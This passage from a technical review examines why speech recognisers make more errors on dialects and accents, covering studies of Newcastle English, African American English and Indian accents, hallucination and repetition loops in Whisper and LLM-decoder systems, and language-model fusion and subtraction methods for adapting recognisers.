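A more direct method is to listen to each error and decide which feature of the dialect probably caused it. Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, did this for 83 speakers recorded in natural conversation. They used Rev AI, a commercial recogniser, because it had done best of four on these recordings, with an average WER of about 32%. Two trained phoneticians classified 3,005 errors that they could link to the dialect:

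| What probably caused the error | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 60.8% | "like" became "lake", "bottom" became "bump" |
| Local words and place names | 19.6% | errors on "aye" (yes), "canny" (good), "Gateshead" |
| Dialect form replaced by a standard one | 9.8% | "me life" became "my life", "four year" became "four years" |
| Grammar, with the meaning lost | 7.8% | "gan" (go) became "gun", "me own" became "New Orleans" |

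The remaining 2% were mostly missing plural endings and American spellings. Words and grammar together account for 37% of the errors, much more than the American counts of grammatical features would suggest, partly because this study includes vocabulary. "Aye", which sounds like the far more common "I", accounts for roughly 200 of the errors by itself.

These categories describe what was unusual in the speech and do not correspond exactly to the two factors in the decision rule. Replacing "gan" with "gun" counts as a grammatical error because "gan" is a dialect verb, but the two words also sound similar. The recogniser may never have learned "gan", or it may have learned it but given it a low probability. Rev AI is a closed product, so outsiders cannot tell which.

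Many of the pronunciation errors replaced a common word with a rarer one, the opposite of what word expectations favour. "Like" became "lake" because of how it sounded, although "like" is much more common in almost any kind of text and a recogniser that relied heavily on word frequencies would have written it. "Work" became "wake" in the same way. Stronger word expectations might have corrected these errors, provided that the more common word also fitted the rest of the sentence.

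The standardised forms are better evidence of word expectations. Rev AI over-corrected "I've never really spoke" to "I've never really spoken" and, in one case, "telly" to "television", which has two more syllables than the speaker said. But pronouns make up 56.5% of these forms, and the Newcastle "me" for "my" differs from the standard word by a single vowel, so sound could have contributed there too.

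To examine the role of pronunciation, Serditova and Tang measured the vowels in "face" and "goat" for 12 speakers. In standard southern English the tongue moves during these vowels, while in Newcastle it often moves less or in another direction. The speakers with the most recognition errors on words with these vowels tended to have the more local pronunciations, though the comparison rests on only a few people.

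*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined about five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. It used CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe speech word for word. About 10% of the transcript was wrong. Most substitutions sounded like what the speaker had said, as when "music or radio" became "music already".

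A substitution that sounds like the original words could still come from the prior, because a candidate usually has to fit the audio reasonably well before the prior can affect the choice. The content of the substitutions is more informative, since many made no sense or were ungrammatical, and a strong prior should make such sequences unlikely. But Harrington and colleagues also give an example of standardised grammar, "they was" turning into "they were", so the errors include both ungrammatical and standardised wording.

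The recordings contained another 69 passages that the researchers themselves could not make out. CrisperWhisper produced words for 57 of them, but nobody can tell whether those words were right. Word expectations would have the most influence on these passages because they contain so little usable sound, yet the error rate excludes them and may therefore be too low. It may also be too low because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting the recogniser's output, and they cite evidence that seeing a transcript affects what people hear.

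### Evidence from vowels and word lists

When everyone reads the same text, differences in vocabulary and grammar disappear. In *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) had people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania read a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and another standard passage. They ran the recordings through DARLA, a transcription tool for linguists that uses a classical recogniser, and found a higher rate of vowel errors for the Tennessee speakers. They traced 50.2% of those speakers' errors to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of changes that includes pronouncing the vowel in "right" without its final glide.

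The figure is a share of vowel errors, so it does not mean that the vowel shift caused half of all the wrong words. A related paper, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, reports a WER for DARLA of 59.5% for Southern speakers from the Appalachian region and 47.2% for Midland speakers. Both rates are far above those of current recognisers. According to the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026), a spot-check suggests that the vowel errors persist in a newer end-to-end system. In a further analysis, vowel shifts still caused most of the errors for speakers who described adjusting or suppressing their accent. Lai suggests that people can change words and features they notice, but have little conscious control over these vowels.

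In the study by Koenecke and colleagues, the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers lived in California, so the effects of region and race may be confused. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided this problem by using 16 people from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups. Each person read single words in the frame "write ___ today". Averaged over four commercial recognisers in 2022, WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. The gap varied by system, and IBM's recogniser had a WER of 21% for both white and African American speakers.

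Scott and colleagues conclude that sound, rather than vocabulary or grammar, remains a primary source of the bias. They checked 200 of the errors by ear and on spectrograms, and about 85% of those they had classed as phonetic did show the expected pronunciation, which supports the claim about sound. But a word list contains no dialect grammar, so the study could not test whether grammar also causes errors. The frame around each word also gives a language model almost no context. If someone's "pen" sounds like "pin", the frame does not indicate which word the speaker meant, whereas "write it with a pen" would.

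### A language model that had seen the answers

If mismatched expectations cause many of the errors, a language model that suits the dialect should remove those errors. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, added such a model to wav2vec2, which has no decoder. They tested it on interviews with 68 speakers in Washington, DC, recorded in 1968 and 1969. They looked at words that many speakers shorten by dropping a final consonant ("cold" sounds like "coal") or by pronouncing "-ing" as "-in".

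| Errors on the selected words | Without language model | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 12,734 | 8,283 |
| Errors that were one sound away from the word as pronounced | 1,006 | 277 |

The language model removed 35% of all the errors and 72% of those one sound away from the correct word. The benefit would almost certainly be smaller for a new speaker of the same dialect, because Mojarad and Tang trained the model on transcripts of the Washington interviews, including the ones they used for the test. The model had therefore learned sequences of up to five words from the same sentences it helped to recognise. The study also has no comparison with a language model of general English, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from matching the dialect and how much from having any language model at all.

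Even when the language model's training data included the correct text, 65% of the errors on these words remained. A better search or a heavier weight on the language model might have removed more of them, but it is hard to blame them mainly on a language model that lacked exposure to the dialect. Shortened pronunciations also raised WER by about the same small amount with and without the language model, 2 to 4 percentage points depending on the kind of word.

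### Gaps in systems from 2021 to 2025

Much of the evidence on causes comes from older recognisers. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether accent gaps have narrowed since. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including Google's Chirp 3, Meta's Omnilingual and several versions of Whisper, on eight datasets. For each dataset, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER.

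Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*. It declined significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. One was L2-Arctic, where the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. The other was OpenSLR-83, which contains accents from the British Isles, but there the gap grew again with each of the last three releases and returned to its average for the whole period.

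Newer systems were sometimes much worse than older ones. On one set of simple sentences, the WER for native speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of Whisper. MMS was built to cover more than 1,000 languages rather than to perform as well as possible in English. Metzger and colleagues argue that part of the problem is that developers routinely check that a new system still works for mainstream American English but seldom check other accents.

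Comparing the standard accent with the one that has the highest error rate gives a larger gap than a typical speaker would experience, especially in a dataset with 22 accents. But the ratio of the error rates would be less useful here, because several systems make almost no mistakes on mainstream American English. When the WER in the denominator is that low, a change from 1% to 2% halves the ratio.

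Accent can also affect judgements that go beyond the transcript. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which people read the same script aloud. Google's and OpenAI's models gave lower scores to speakers from China and Nigeria than to Americans and Britons.

In seven of the eight datasets Metzger and colleagues used, people read set texts, so the speakers' own vocabulary and grammar contribute little to those gaps. The eighth contains unscripted speech by people who learned English as a second language. Some of the latest systems had gaps of about 20 points on unscripted speech, compared with about 10 on simple scripted sentences. Unfamiliar wording may be part of the reason. But people also speak less carefully when they are not reading, and the systems recognized Korean accents worst in the unscripted recordings and Vietnamese accents worst in the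 scripted ones from the same collection.

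## Whether stronger language models inside the recogniser widen the gaps

The newest recognisers write their transcripts with a large language model trained mostly on standard written English. This model could replace dialect grammar with standard grammar more often than an older recogniser would, for example by writing "I'll be in my office" when the speaker said "I be in my office", meaning that they are usually there.

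A stronger language model could also narrow the gaps. When someone with an unfamiliar accent uses ordinary words, better word expectations can make up for weak acoustic evidence. A stronger model should therefore help people with unusual pronunciation and hurt people with unusual words or grammar, though many dialect speakers belong to both groups.

### Nine recognisers on identical sentences

Ginjala and colleagues compared nine recognisers. One was wav2vec2, which has no language model. Three were different sizes of Whisper, which learned its word prior from transcripts, and the other five used a pretrained LLM as the decoder. Most of the roughly 43,000 recordings came from Fair-Speech, which uses identical prompts, and Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences from Wikipedia. Each ratio in the table is the WER of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group.

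| Recogniser | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Ratio across seven ethnic groups | Ratio across six accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 4.04 | 3.23 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 3.28 | 3.15 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 3.13 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.68 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.03 | 1.82 |
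| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 3.47 | 2.00 |
| Granite Speech 2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 2.53 | 3.30 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.28 | 3.74 |

Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group with all nine recognisers. Wav2vec2 had the lowest ratio between groups' WERs, but only because it did badly for everyone. The larger Qwen3-ASR model made the fewest errors for Black speakers, yet its ratio was almost twice that of wav2vec2.

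Ginjala and colleagues conclude that LLM decoders do not widen racial gaps, since their error ratios (2.28 to 3.68) are no worse overall than Whisper's (3.13 to 4.04). But this depends on which groups are compared, because Whisper's best results were for Asian speakers. Between Black and white speakers alone, the ratio is 1.1 to 1.8 for Whisper, 1.3 to 1.6 for Granite and 2.4 to 3.7 for the three recognisers built on Qwen language models. Replacing Whisper large-v3 with the larger Qwen3-ASR would reduce errors per 1,000 words by about 18 for Black speakers and 66 for white speakers, widening the gap between them from 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points.

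The type of decoder does not explain this well, because Granite also has an LLM but its ratios are similar to Whisper's. The white speakers' results may depend on a particular subset of recordings. For speakers aged 46 to 65, Whisper large-v3 and the smaller Granite model both had a WER of 11.4%, their highest for any age group, while the larger Qwen3-ASR had 2.8%, its lowest. The study does not report what made those recordings difficult.

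### How a recogniser writes words that nobody said

The accent results depend heavily on hallucination, which starts when the sound is weak or missing and the decoder relies on its learned word expectations instead. At each step, the decoder can choose either another token or a marker that ends the transcript. It should choose the end marker when nobody is speaking, but a common opening word can score higher.

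That word then becomes context for the next one. After "thank you for", "watching" is a likely continuation whatever the audio contains. The decoder can complete a whole sentence this way, and it will be fluent because the prior assigns higher probability to fluent text.

A repetition loop forms when the text so far makes its own repetition the most likely continuation. Suppose the decoder has written "the first day of" twice. The most likely next word is now "the", because "the" came next last time. A greedy search picks it, and one phrase later the context is almost the same, so the search makes the same choice again. The loop continues until the end marker becomes the most likely next token or the software reaches its length limit. A CTC recogniser cannot get stuck like this, because it does not use its own output as context.

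Invented text can be hard to spot when it fits the conversation. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) describes an interview in which a woman talked about her mother's death and Whisper added a sentence about mourning a beloved wife. Whisper invented sentences in four of the study's 16 conversations.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The researchers transcribed each recording twice and looked for extra text that changed between the runs. When someone said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time and one about egg wash the second.

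They confirmed hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with hallucinations, 38% contained something harmful, such as invented violence, family relationships or illnesses. The method misses any hallucination that was the same both times, so the true rate was probably higher.

Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses are a plausible reason, since 41% of the aphasia recordings' duration had no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. But among speakers with aphasia, recordings with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% against 40.6%), so pauses explain just part of the gap.

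By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the service, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced hallucinations. Koenecke and colleagues found none when they ran the same recordings through services from five other companies. That comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had hallucinated.

Recognisers with LLM decoders also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR produced text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio for 35.5%. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings without speech in an earlier study cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 86.9% for the same model in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse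 AutoEncoders* (2026). The studies used different recordings, so these rates cannot be used to rank the systems.

Aparin and colleagues also found that the output of Whisper's encoder contains information that distinguishes recordings likely to cause hallucinations. Adjusting that output cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with only a small loss of accuracy on speech. The decoder therefore seems to make poor use of information it already receives.

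### Hallucination on unfamiliar material

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, measured how often speech recognisers hallucinate on material that differs from audiobooks. They used an LLM, GPT-4o mini, to classify each output as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the correct transcript. For Whisper large-v3, the share of recordings with a hallucination was 0.3% on LibriSpeech audiobooks, 4.5% on mock medical consultations, 15.4% on US Supreme Court recordings and 17.6% on air traffic control. Rates were higher on collections that differed more from LibriSpeech, with a correlation of 0.91. These collections differ from audiobooks in both sound and words, so the correlation does not show which mattered more.

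Atwany and colleagues conclude that recognisers without a decoder hallucinate less relative to their other errors. But one such recogniser, a version of wav2vec2, had a hallucination rate of 13.7% on the medical consultations, three times that of Whisper large-v3. The model that judged the transcripts was given only text, so it may have classified badly garbled words as inventions. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 60% of a sample of poor transcripts, while two people agreed with each other on 71%. Qwen2-Audio had a rate of 22.8% on the same consultations, so building a recogniser on a pretrained LLM does not reliably prevent hallucination.

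### Indian accents, silence and missing sound

In the Common Voice test by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 did better than Whisper small on five of the six accents but worse on Indian accents:

| Whisper version | Substitutions | Insertions | WER, Indian accents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.9% | 3.2% | 17.6% | 15.9–19.5% |
| Medium | 10.0% | 1.5% | 13.2% | 11.8–14.6% |
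| Large-v3 | 8.3% | 9.6% | 19.0% | 9.5–43.5% |

Half of large-v3's errors were insertions. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". It transcribed a sentence about a man unpopular with junior officers as "the 1st day of", repeated.

Large-v3 substituted fewer words than the smaller versions did, which suggests that it recognised the accent better. With the medium version's insertion rate, its WER would have been about 10.9%. Large-v3 inserted 495 words across 511 recordings, but one or two repetition loops could account for most of them. A single transcript could run to 440 tokens, and the researchers classed 449 of the inserted words as repetitions or function words, which a loop such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of" produces in large numbers. If most of the insertions came from so few recordings, this would also explain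 the very wide confidence interval. The result therefore does not establish that large-v3 is generally worse than Whisper small on Indian accents.

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. On its recordings of customer service calls, large-v3 had a WER of 11.9% for Indian accents, below its average of 15.0% across 14 accents. The previous version, large-v2, had 33.0%.

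Ginjala and colleagues then degraded the recordings with noise, echo, inserted silence and masking, each at three levels of severity. Inserting silence equal to 25% of a recording's length more than quadrupled Whisper small's WER for African accents but barely changed its WER for Canadian accents. The ratio of the worst accent's WER to the best accent's rose from 3.2 to 15.0, then fell back to near 3.2 when more silence was inserted.

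A single loop of about 340 words would be enough to explain this rise, which looks like a severe bias. There were only 51 African-accented recordings, and the published error rates imply that they contained about 520 words in total. With 75% silence, Whisper large-v3's WER rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England and fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents. The researchers describe this as silence redistributing bias between groups, but a few loops, in whichever recordings happened to trigger them, would produce the same pattern.

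Masking replaces short stretches of a recording with nothing, so the decoder has to guess the missing words. The table shows what happened when the researchers masked 30% of each Fair-Speech recording:

| Recogniser | WER | Inserted words | Share that were repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite Speech 2B | 43.4% | 7,689 | about half |
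| Granite Speech 8B | 38.4% | 10,187 | about half |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |

Less than 2% of wav2vec2's insertions were repetitions, which fits the explanation that loops come from a decoder using its own output as input. Whisper small inserted 38 times as many words as Qwen3-ASR. Whisper's higher limit of 440 tokens per transcript, compared with 256 for the LLM decoders, accounts for little of the difference. Whisper may loop less in everyday use, because its usual software detects repetitive text and retries with some randomness, whereas this test used only greedy search.

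The error ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine recognisers under this masking, because WER rose so much for every group. Moderate noise instead raised the accent ratio of the larger Qwen3-ASR, which had the smallest ratio on clean recordings, from 1.8 to 3.0. Its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones.

### The case for audio compression

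Ginjala and colleagues argue that audio compression matters more than the size of the language model. An LLM decoder receives a shortened version of the encoded audio, which can lose details that distinguish similar sounds. They class Qwen3-ASR's compression as low, Canary-Qwen's as medium and Granite's as high. Granite uses a Q-former, a network that summarises each stretch of audio in a small number of vectors. Among the models of roughly two billion parameters, the accent ratio rises with compression, from 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR to 2.00 for Canary-Qwen and 3.30 for Granite. Repetition under masking also rises with compression.

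Beck and colleagues' recordings show a similar pattern for accents. Across 14 accents, the highest WER was about 2.4 times the lowest for the larger Qwen3-ASR and for Canary-Qwen, and about 3.0 times the lowest for both Granite models.

Compression is only one of several possible causes. The three families of recognisers cover only three levels of compression, and they also differ in their encoders, language models and training data. The two Granite models share an encoder and have the same compression, yet on Indian accents the larger one inserted 111 repeated words and the smaller one inserted none. The order reverses for ethnicity, where the smaller Granite has a lower ratio (2.53) than the larger Qwen3-ASR (3.03). To isolate the effect of compression, researchers would have to train the same recogniser several times and change only how much it shortens the audio.

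Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that training data are an equally plausible explanation. The version of wav2vec2 they used learned to transcribe from 960 hours of audiobooks, a tiny fraction of the speech that Qwen3-ASR's encoder learned from, so we can learn little about what a language model adds by comparing the two. On speech from the Chinese city of Wenzhou, the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* gives a character error rate of 14.2% for its own system and nearly 65% for each of two competitors. A difference that large probably has more to do with how much Wenzhou speech each system had learned from than with the type of decoder.

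The test sentences may also have favoured the LLM decoders, because Common Voice uses sentences from Wikipedia and some of them may have been in the models' training data. Ginjala and colleagues doubt that this matters, partly because the LLM decoders kept their advantage when the audio was heavily masked. But a memorised sentence would help most when part of the audio is missing, and at least 70% of each recording was still audible. A strong word prior works best when an accented speaker reads a familiar sentence, because it can correct for the unfamiliar sounds without replacing any unusual words.

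### Speech that keeps its dialect grammar

People in both collections read prepared sentences, so the study could detect the help a strong prior gives but little of the harm it may do to dialect grammar and word choice.

Beck and colleagues come closer to a fair test. They recorded 156 people improvising calls between customers and agents, and their reference transcripts keep non-standard grammar and dialect words. A recogniser that standardises the grammar therefore gets a higher WER. The table compares speakers of African American English with speakers of general American English:

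| Recogniser | Design | WER, African American English | WER, general American | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet v3 | Transducer | 8.1% | 5.5% | 1.5 |
| Canary-1B v2 | Encoder-decoder | 9.9% | 7.6% | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 15.3% | 9.9% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM decoder | 7.2% | 5.0% | 1.4 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | LLM decoder | 7.9% | 5.8% | 1.4 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | LLM decoder | 9.2% | 6.2% | 1.5 |
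| Granite Speech 8B | LLM decoder | 10.7% | 7.5% | 1.4 |

The LLM decoders have similar ratios to the other designs. This is the best evidence that a pretrained language model does not by itself widen the gap in unscripted speech. But only ten people represented African American English, nine of them women, and they may have used less dialect grammar when playing a customer service agent than they would at home.

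An average over all words could also hide the effect. In the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues analysed in 2020, one extra error for each grammatical feature would have added about 1.1 percentage points to WER, a small part of the gap. The same 1.1 points would be half of Qwen3-ASR's 2.2-point gap here. As recognisers get better at unfamiliar sounds, grammar could account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

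LLM decoders are not consistently better for less common accents. Metzger and colleagues found that Canary-Qwen had a higher word error rate than an earlier Whisper model, by 6.7 percentage points for Cantonese-accented English and 10.1 points for speakers of Nkore.

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied the missing "is" or "are" in sentences such as "she happy". They tested two classical recognisers with separate language models, two versions of wav2vec2 without a language model, and the smallest English version of Whisper on interviews with 223 people. WER was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher in utterances with the verb missing than in those that included it. Dropping a final consonant raised WER by about 3 points at most.

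The word prior may not be the main reason for this difference. The increases were 11.1 and 13.0 points for the two wav2vec2 models, close to Whisper's 11.7. Leaving out a word also shortens the utterance, which raises WER even if the number of errors stays the same. If a recogniser gets only "happy" wrong, its WER is 33% for "she is happy" and 50% for "she happy". Mojarad and Tang did not adjust for length in this comparison.

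Another of their results avoids that problem. They checked whether recognisers correctly transcribed a particular word elsewhere in the utterance, such as "test". All five got the word right less often when the verb was missing. The effect was largest for Whisper, whose odds of getting it right were about 1.6 times as high when the verb was present. Unfamiliar grammar may have made the surrounding words harder to predict, but speakers may also speak less clearly when they drop the verb. Mojarad and Tang did not test any LLM decoders or check whether the recognisers added the missing verb.

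*A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) examined how recognisers handle dialect grammar when converting read-aloud Franconian, Bavarian and Alemannic speech into standard German. The best recogniser only sometimes standardised the grammar, and its output often stayed closer to the dialect's constructions.

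## Changing the word prior without retraining the recogniser

Engineers can often correct an unsuitable word prior without retraining the recogniser. Most of the methods need only text or a list of words, so they suit a hospital that has thousands of written notes but no transcribed recordings of its doctors.

### Adding a language model of the field

The most popular method, according to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, is shallow fusion. Engineers train an external language model on text from the field and add its score to the recogniser's own while the beam search is running:

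log P(W|X) + λ log P_field(W)

The weight λ controls how much the new model counts. The classical decision rule has a similar form, but its first term contains only acoustic evidence. An end-to-end recogniser's P(W|X) already includes its internal language model, so fusion adds a second prior.

In the invented example of the clinician who dictates "ileus", the recogniser gave "alias" five times the probability of "ileus", so the log-odds for "ileus" were −1.6. Suppose a language model built from medical notes gives "ileus" 1,000 times the probability of "alias", for log-odds of +6.9. Weighted by λ = 0.2, this adds 1.4. The total is −0.2, so the recogniser still outputs "alias", but by a narrow margin.

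Any λ above about 0.23 would fix this error, but the same weight applies to every other word. Where the internal and medical models agree, fusion counts the same expectation twice. Suppose a doctor says "the patient had pain", and both models favour "has" over "had" by 50 to 1. At λ = 1 they together favour "has" by 2,500 to 1, so the recogniser writes "has" even if the audio fits "had" 1,000 times as well.

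Fusion can still help a lot. Futami and Kawahara (2026), in *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on audiobooks and tested it on companies' earnings calls, adapting it with only text from the calls. Fusion removed almost a fifth of the errors.

A large general-purpose language model may be a poor external model before fine-tuning. In *LLMs and Speech*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity (lower is better) on the transcripts of a mixed English speech collection. An LLM with 7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 131, while a model with 0.4 billion parameters trained only on transcripts from that collection had 73. Fine-tuning the LLM on the smaller model's training transcripts lowered its perplexity to 45.

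### Subtracting the recogniser's own prior

The remedy for double counting is to remove the internal language model's score while adding the new one. This follows from Bayes' rule if a given sequence of words sounds the same in the new field as in the training data. The recogniser's P(W|X) is then proportional to P(X|W) times its internal prior, and the new field needs P(X|W) times the field's prior. Dividing by the old prior and multiplying by the new one makes the exchange. With logarithms and weights, the score becomes

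log P(W|X) + λ log P_field(W) − α log P_ILM(W)

where P_ILM is an estimate of the internal language model. If both weights are 1 and the estimate is perfect, the new prior fully replaces the old one. In practice engineers tune both weights on held-out recordings. For "ileus" against "alias", small weights are enough:

| Part of the score | Fusion alone, λ = 0.2 | Fusion and subtraction, λ = 0.2, α = 0.2 |
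|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's own log-odds | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Medical model, 0.2 × 6.9 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Internal model, −0.2 × −4.6 | – | +0.9 |
| Total | −0.2 | +0.7 |

"Ileus" now wins by 2 to 1. Full subtraction, with both weights at 1, also corrects the sentence about pain. Only the medical model's odds of 50 to 1 remain, and "had" wins by 20 to 1.

Weights that are too large cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a receptionist on the surgical ward says "alias", and the audio fits it 20 times as well as "ileus". With both weights at 0.2, "alias" wins by 200 to 1. With both at 1, the medical prior of 1,000 to 1 outweighs the audio, and the recogniser writes "ileus" by 50 to 1. If "ileus" is only ten times as common as "alias" in speech on that ward, "alias" should have won by 2 to 1. Written notes can exaggerate how often people say a medical term aloud, and a large λ increases the effect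 of that exaggeration on the transcript.

A large α also makes errors more likely when the audio is bad, because the general prior helps correct them. When a lorry drowned out part of "she wrote under an alias", the prior kept "alias" in the transcript. Without a new model to replace the prior, any α above about 0.65 would change the word to "ileus". If α is above 1, words score higher simply because they are rare in the training transcripts.

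### Estimating what to subtract

The main ways to approximate the internal language model date from 2019 to 2021, and researchers still use versions of them.

The density ratio method, introduced in 2019, trains a separate language model on the recogniser's training transcripts and subtracts that model's score from the recogniser's. It works with any recogniser whose training transcripts are available, but it requires running another model, which may learn different word expectations from the transcripts than the recogniser did.

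The hybrid autoregressive transducer, from 2020, builds an estimate of the word prior into the recogniser. The network predicts separately whether to output anything at a given moment and which token to output. Engineers can then remove the encoder's contribution and use the remaining token probabilities as the estimate. This requires training a recogniser with that design from the start.

Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to ordinary transducers and encoder-decoder models in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*. They set the audio part of the network's input to zero, so that the network predicted each token from the previous tokens alone. This approximates the internal language model well if the later layers roughly add together separate contributions from sound and text. With recognisers trained on 30,000 hours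 of speech, the method reduced errors by up to 15.5% relative to shallow fusion on audiobooks, a new domain for these recognisers. It also did better than density ratio without needing the extra model.

Subtraction can help even when the subject stays the same. Zeyer, Merboldt and colleagues (2021) trained and tested on audiobooks in *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction*, and subtraction reduced errors by over 14% compared with fusion alone. But *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) warns that zeroing the audio may be too simple and imprecise. A network that has always had audio as input may behave oddly without it.

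Subtraction is now common in research systems. Raissi and colleagues applied it to all their transducers and their encoder-decoder model in 2025, though the token-based transducer still struggled with biomedical text. In *WhisTLE*, Pandey, Kumar and Tang (2025) estimated Whisper's internal language model by giving the encoder silence. This estimate may reflect the text Whisper has learned to produce when nobody speaks rather than its average word expectations.

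Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on one collection and tested it on others, with an external model that used three-word sequences from the new collection. The table shows word error rates for the large version on two of the four test collections:

| Whisper fine-tuned on | Test speech | No change | Fusion | Fusion and subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Acted British storytelling | 14.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
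| Common Voice | Accents of the British Isles | 9.5% | 11.3% | 4.2% |
| LibriSpeech | Acted British storytelling | 11.8% | 84.5% | 34.3% |
| LibriSpeech | Accents of the British Isles | 9.4% | 32.9% | 19.4% |

The rise from 11.8% to 84.5% occurred with the best of four values of λ, from 0.10 to 0.75. Pandey and colleagues attribute it mainly to hallucinations, which fusion made far more frequent because it did not correct for the prior already in the decoder. Subtraction reduced the damage, but the LibriSpeech version still performed worse than the unmodified recogniser. Across all their tests with two sizes of Whisper, fusion lowered WER in 27% of cases and subtraction in 44%.

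These results may understate how well subtraction works, because the researchers kept the λ that worked best for fusion alone instead of tuning the two weights together. They also suggest that subtraction works better when the recogniser has learned from varied recordings, since Common Voice has many more accents and microphones than LibriSpeech. A team that tries fusion on Whisper should include λ = 0 among the weights it tests.

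### Subtraction with an LLM decoder

The same subtraction works for a recogniser whose decoder is a large language model (LLM). Futami and Kawahara used the density ratio method, fine-tuning one copy of the decoder's original LLM on text from the new field and another on the recogniser's training transcripts. They then added the first copy's score to the recogniser's score and subtracted the second's. Because both copies started from the decoder's original LLM, the subtracted score should reflect the web text that LLM learned from as well as the speech transcripts.

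| Method | WER on earnings calls | Parameters in use | Processing time per second of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.2% | 1.4 billion | 0.40 s |
| Fusion | 9.1% | 2.4 billion | 0.49 s |
| Fusion and subtraction | 9.0% | 3.4 billion | 0.56 s |
| Rescoring five candidates | 9.8% | 2.4 billion | 0.41 s |
| Merging | 10.6% | 1.4 billion | 0.40 s |
| Merging, fusion and subtraction | 8.8% | 3.4 billion | 0.55 s |

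Nearly all the benefit came from adding the new model. Subtraction lowered WER by another 0.1 percentage points but required a third model. In a Japanese test of adaptation from everyday speeches to academic talks, fusion lowered the character error rate from 13.9% to 12.8%, and subtraction lowered it to 12.5%. The gains also shrank when the search kept fewer than five candidates, and many LLM-based recognisers keep only one.

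Merging avoids running extra models. Fine-tuning an LLM on new text changes its weights, and Futami and Kawahara added a scaled copy of those changes to the recogniser's decoder. The result is a single network of the original size. However, merging improved recognition much less than fusion did, and recognition collapsed when they scaled the changes up too far.

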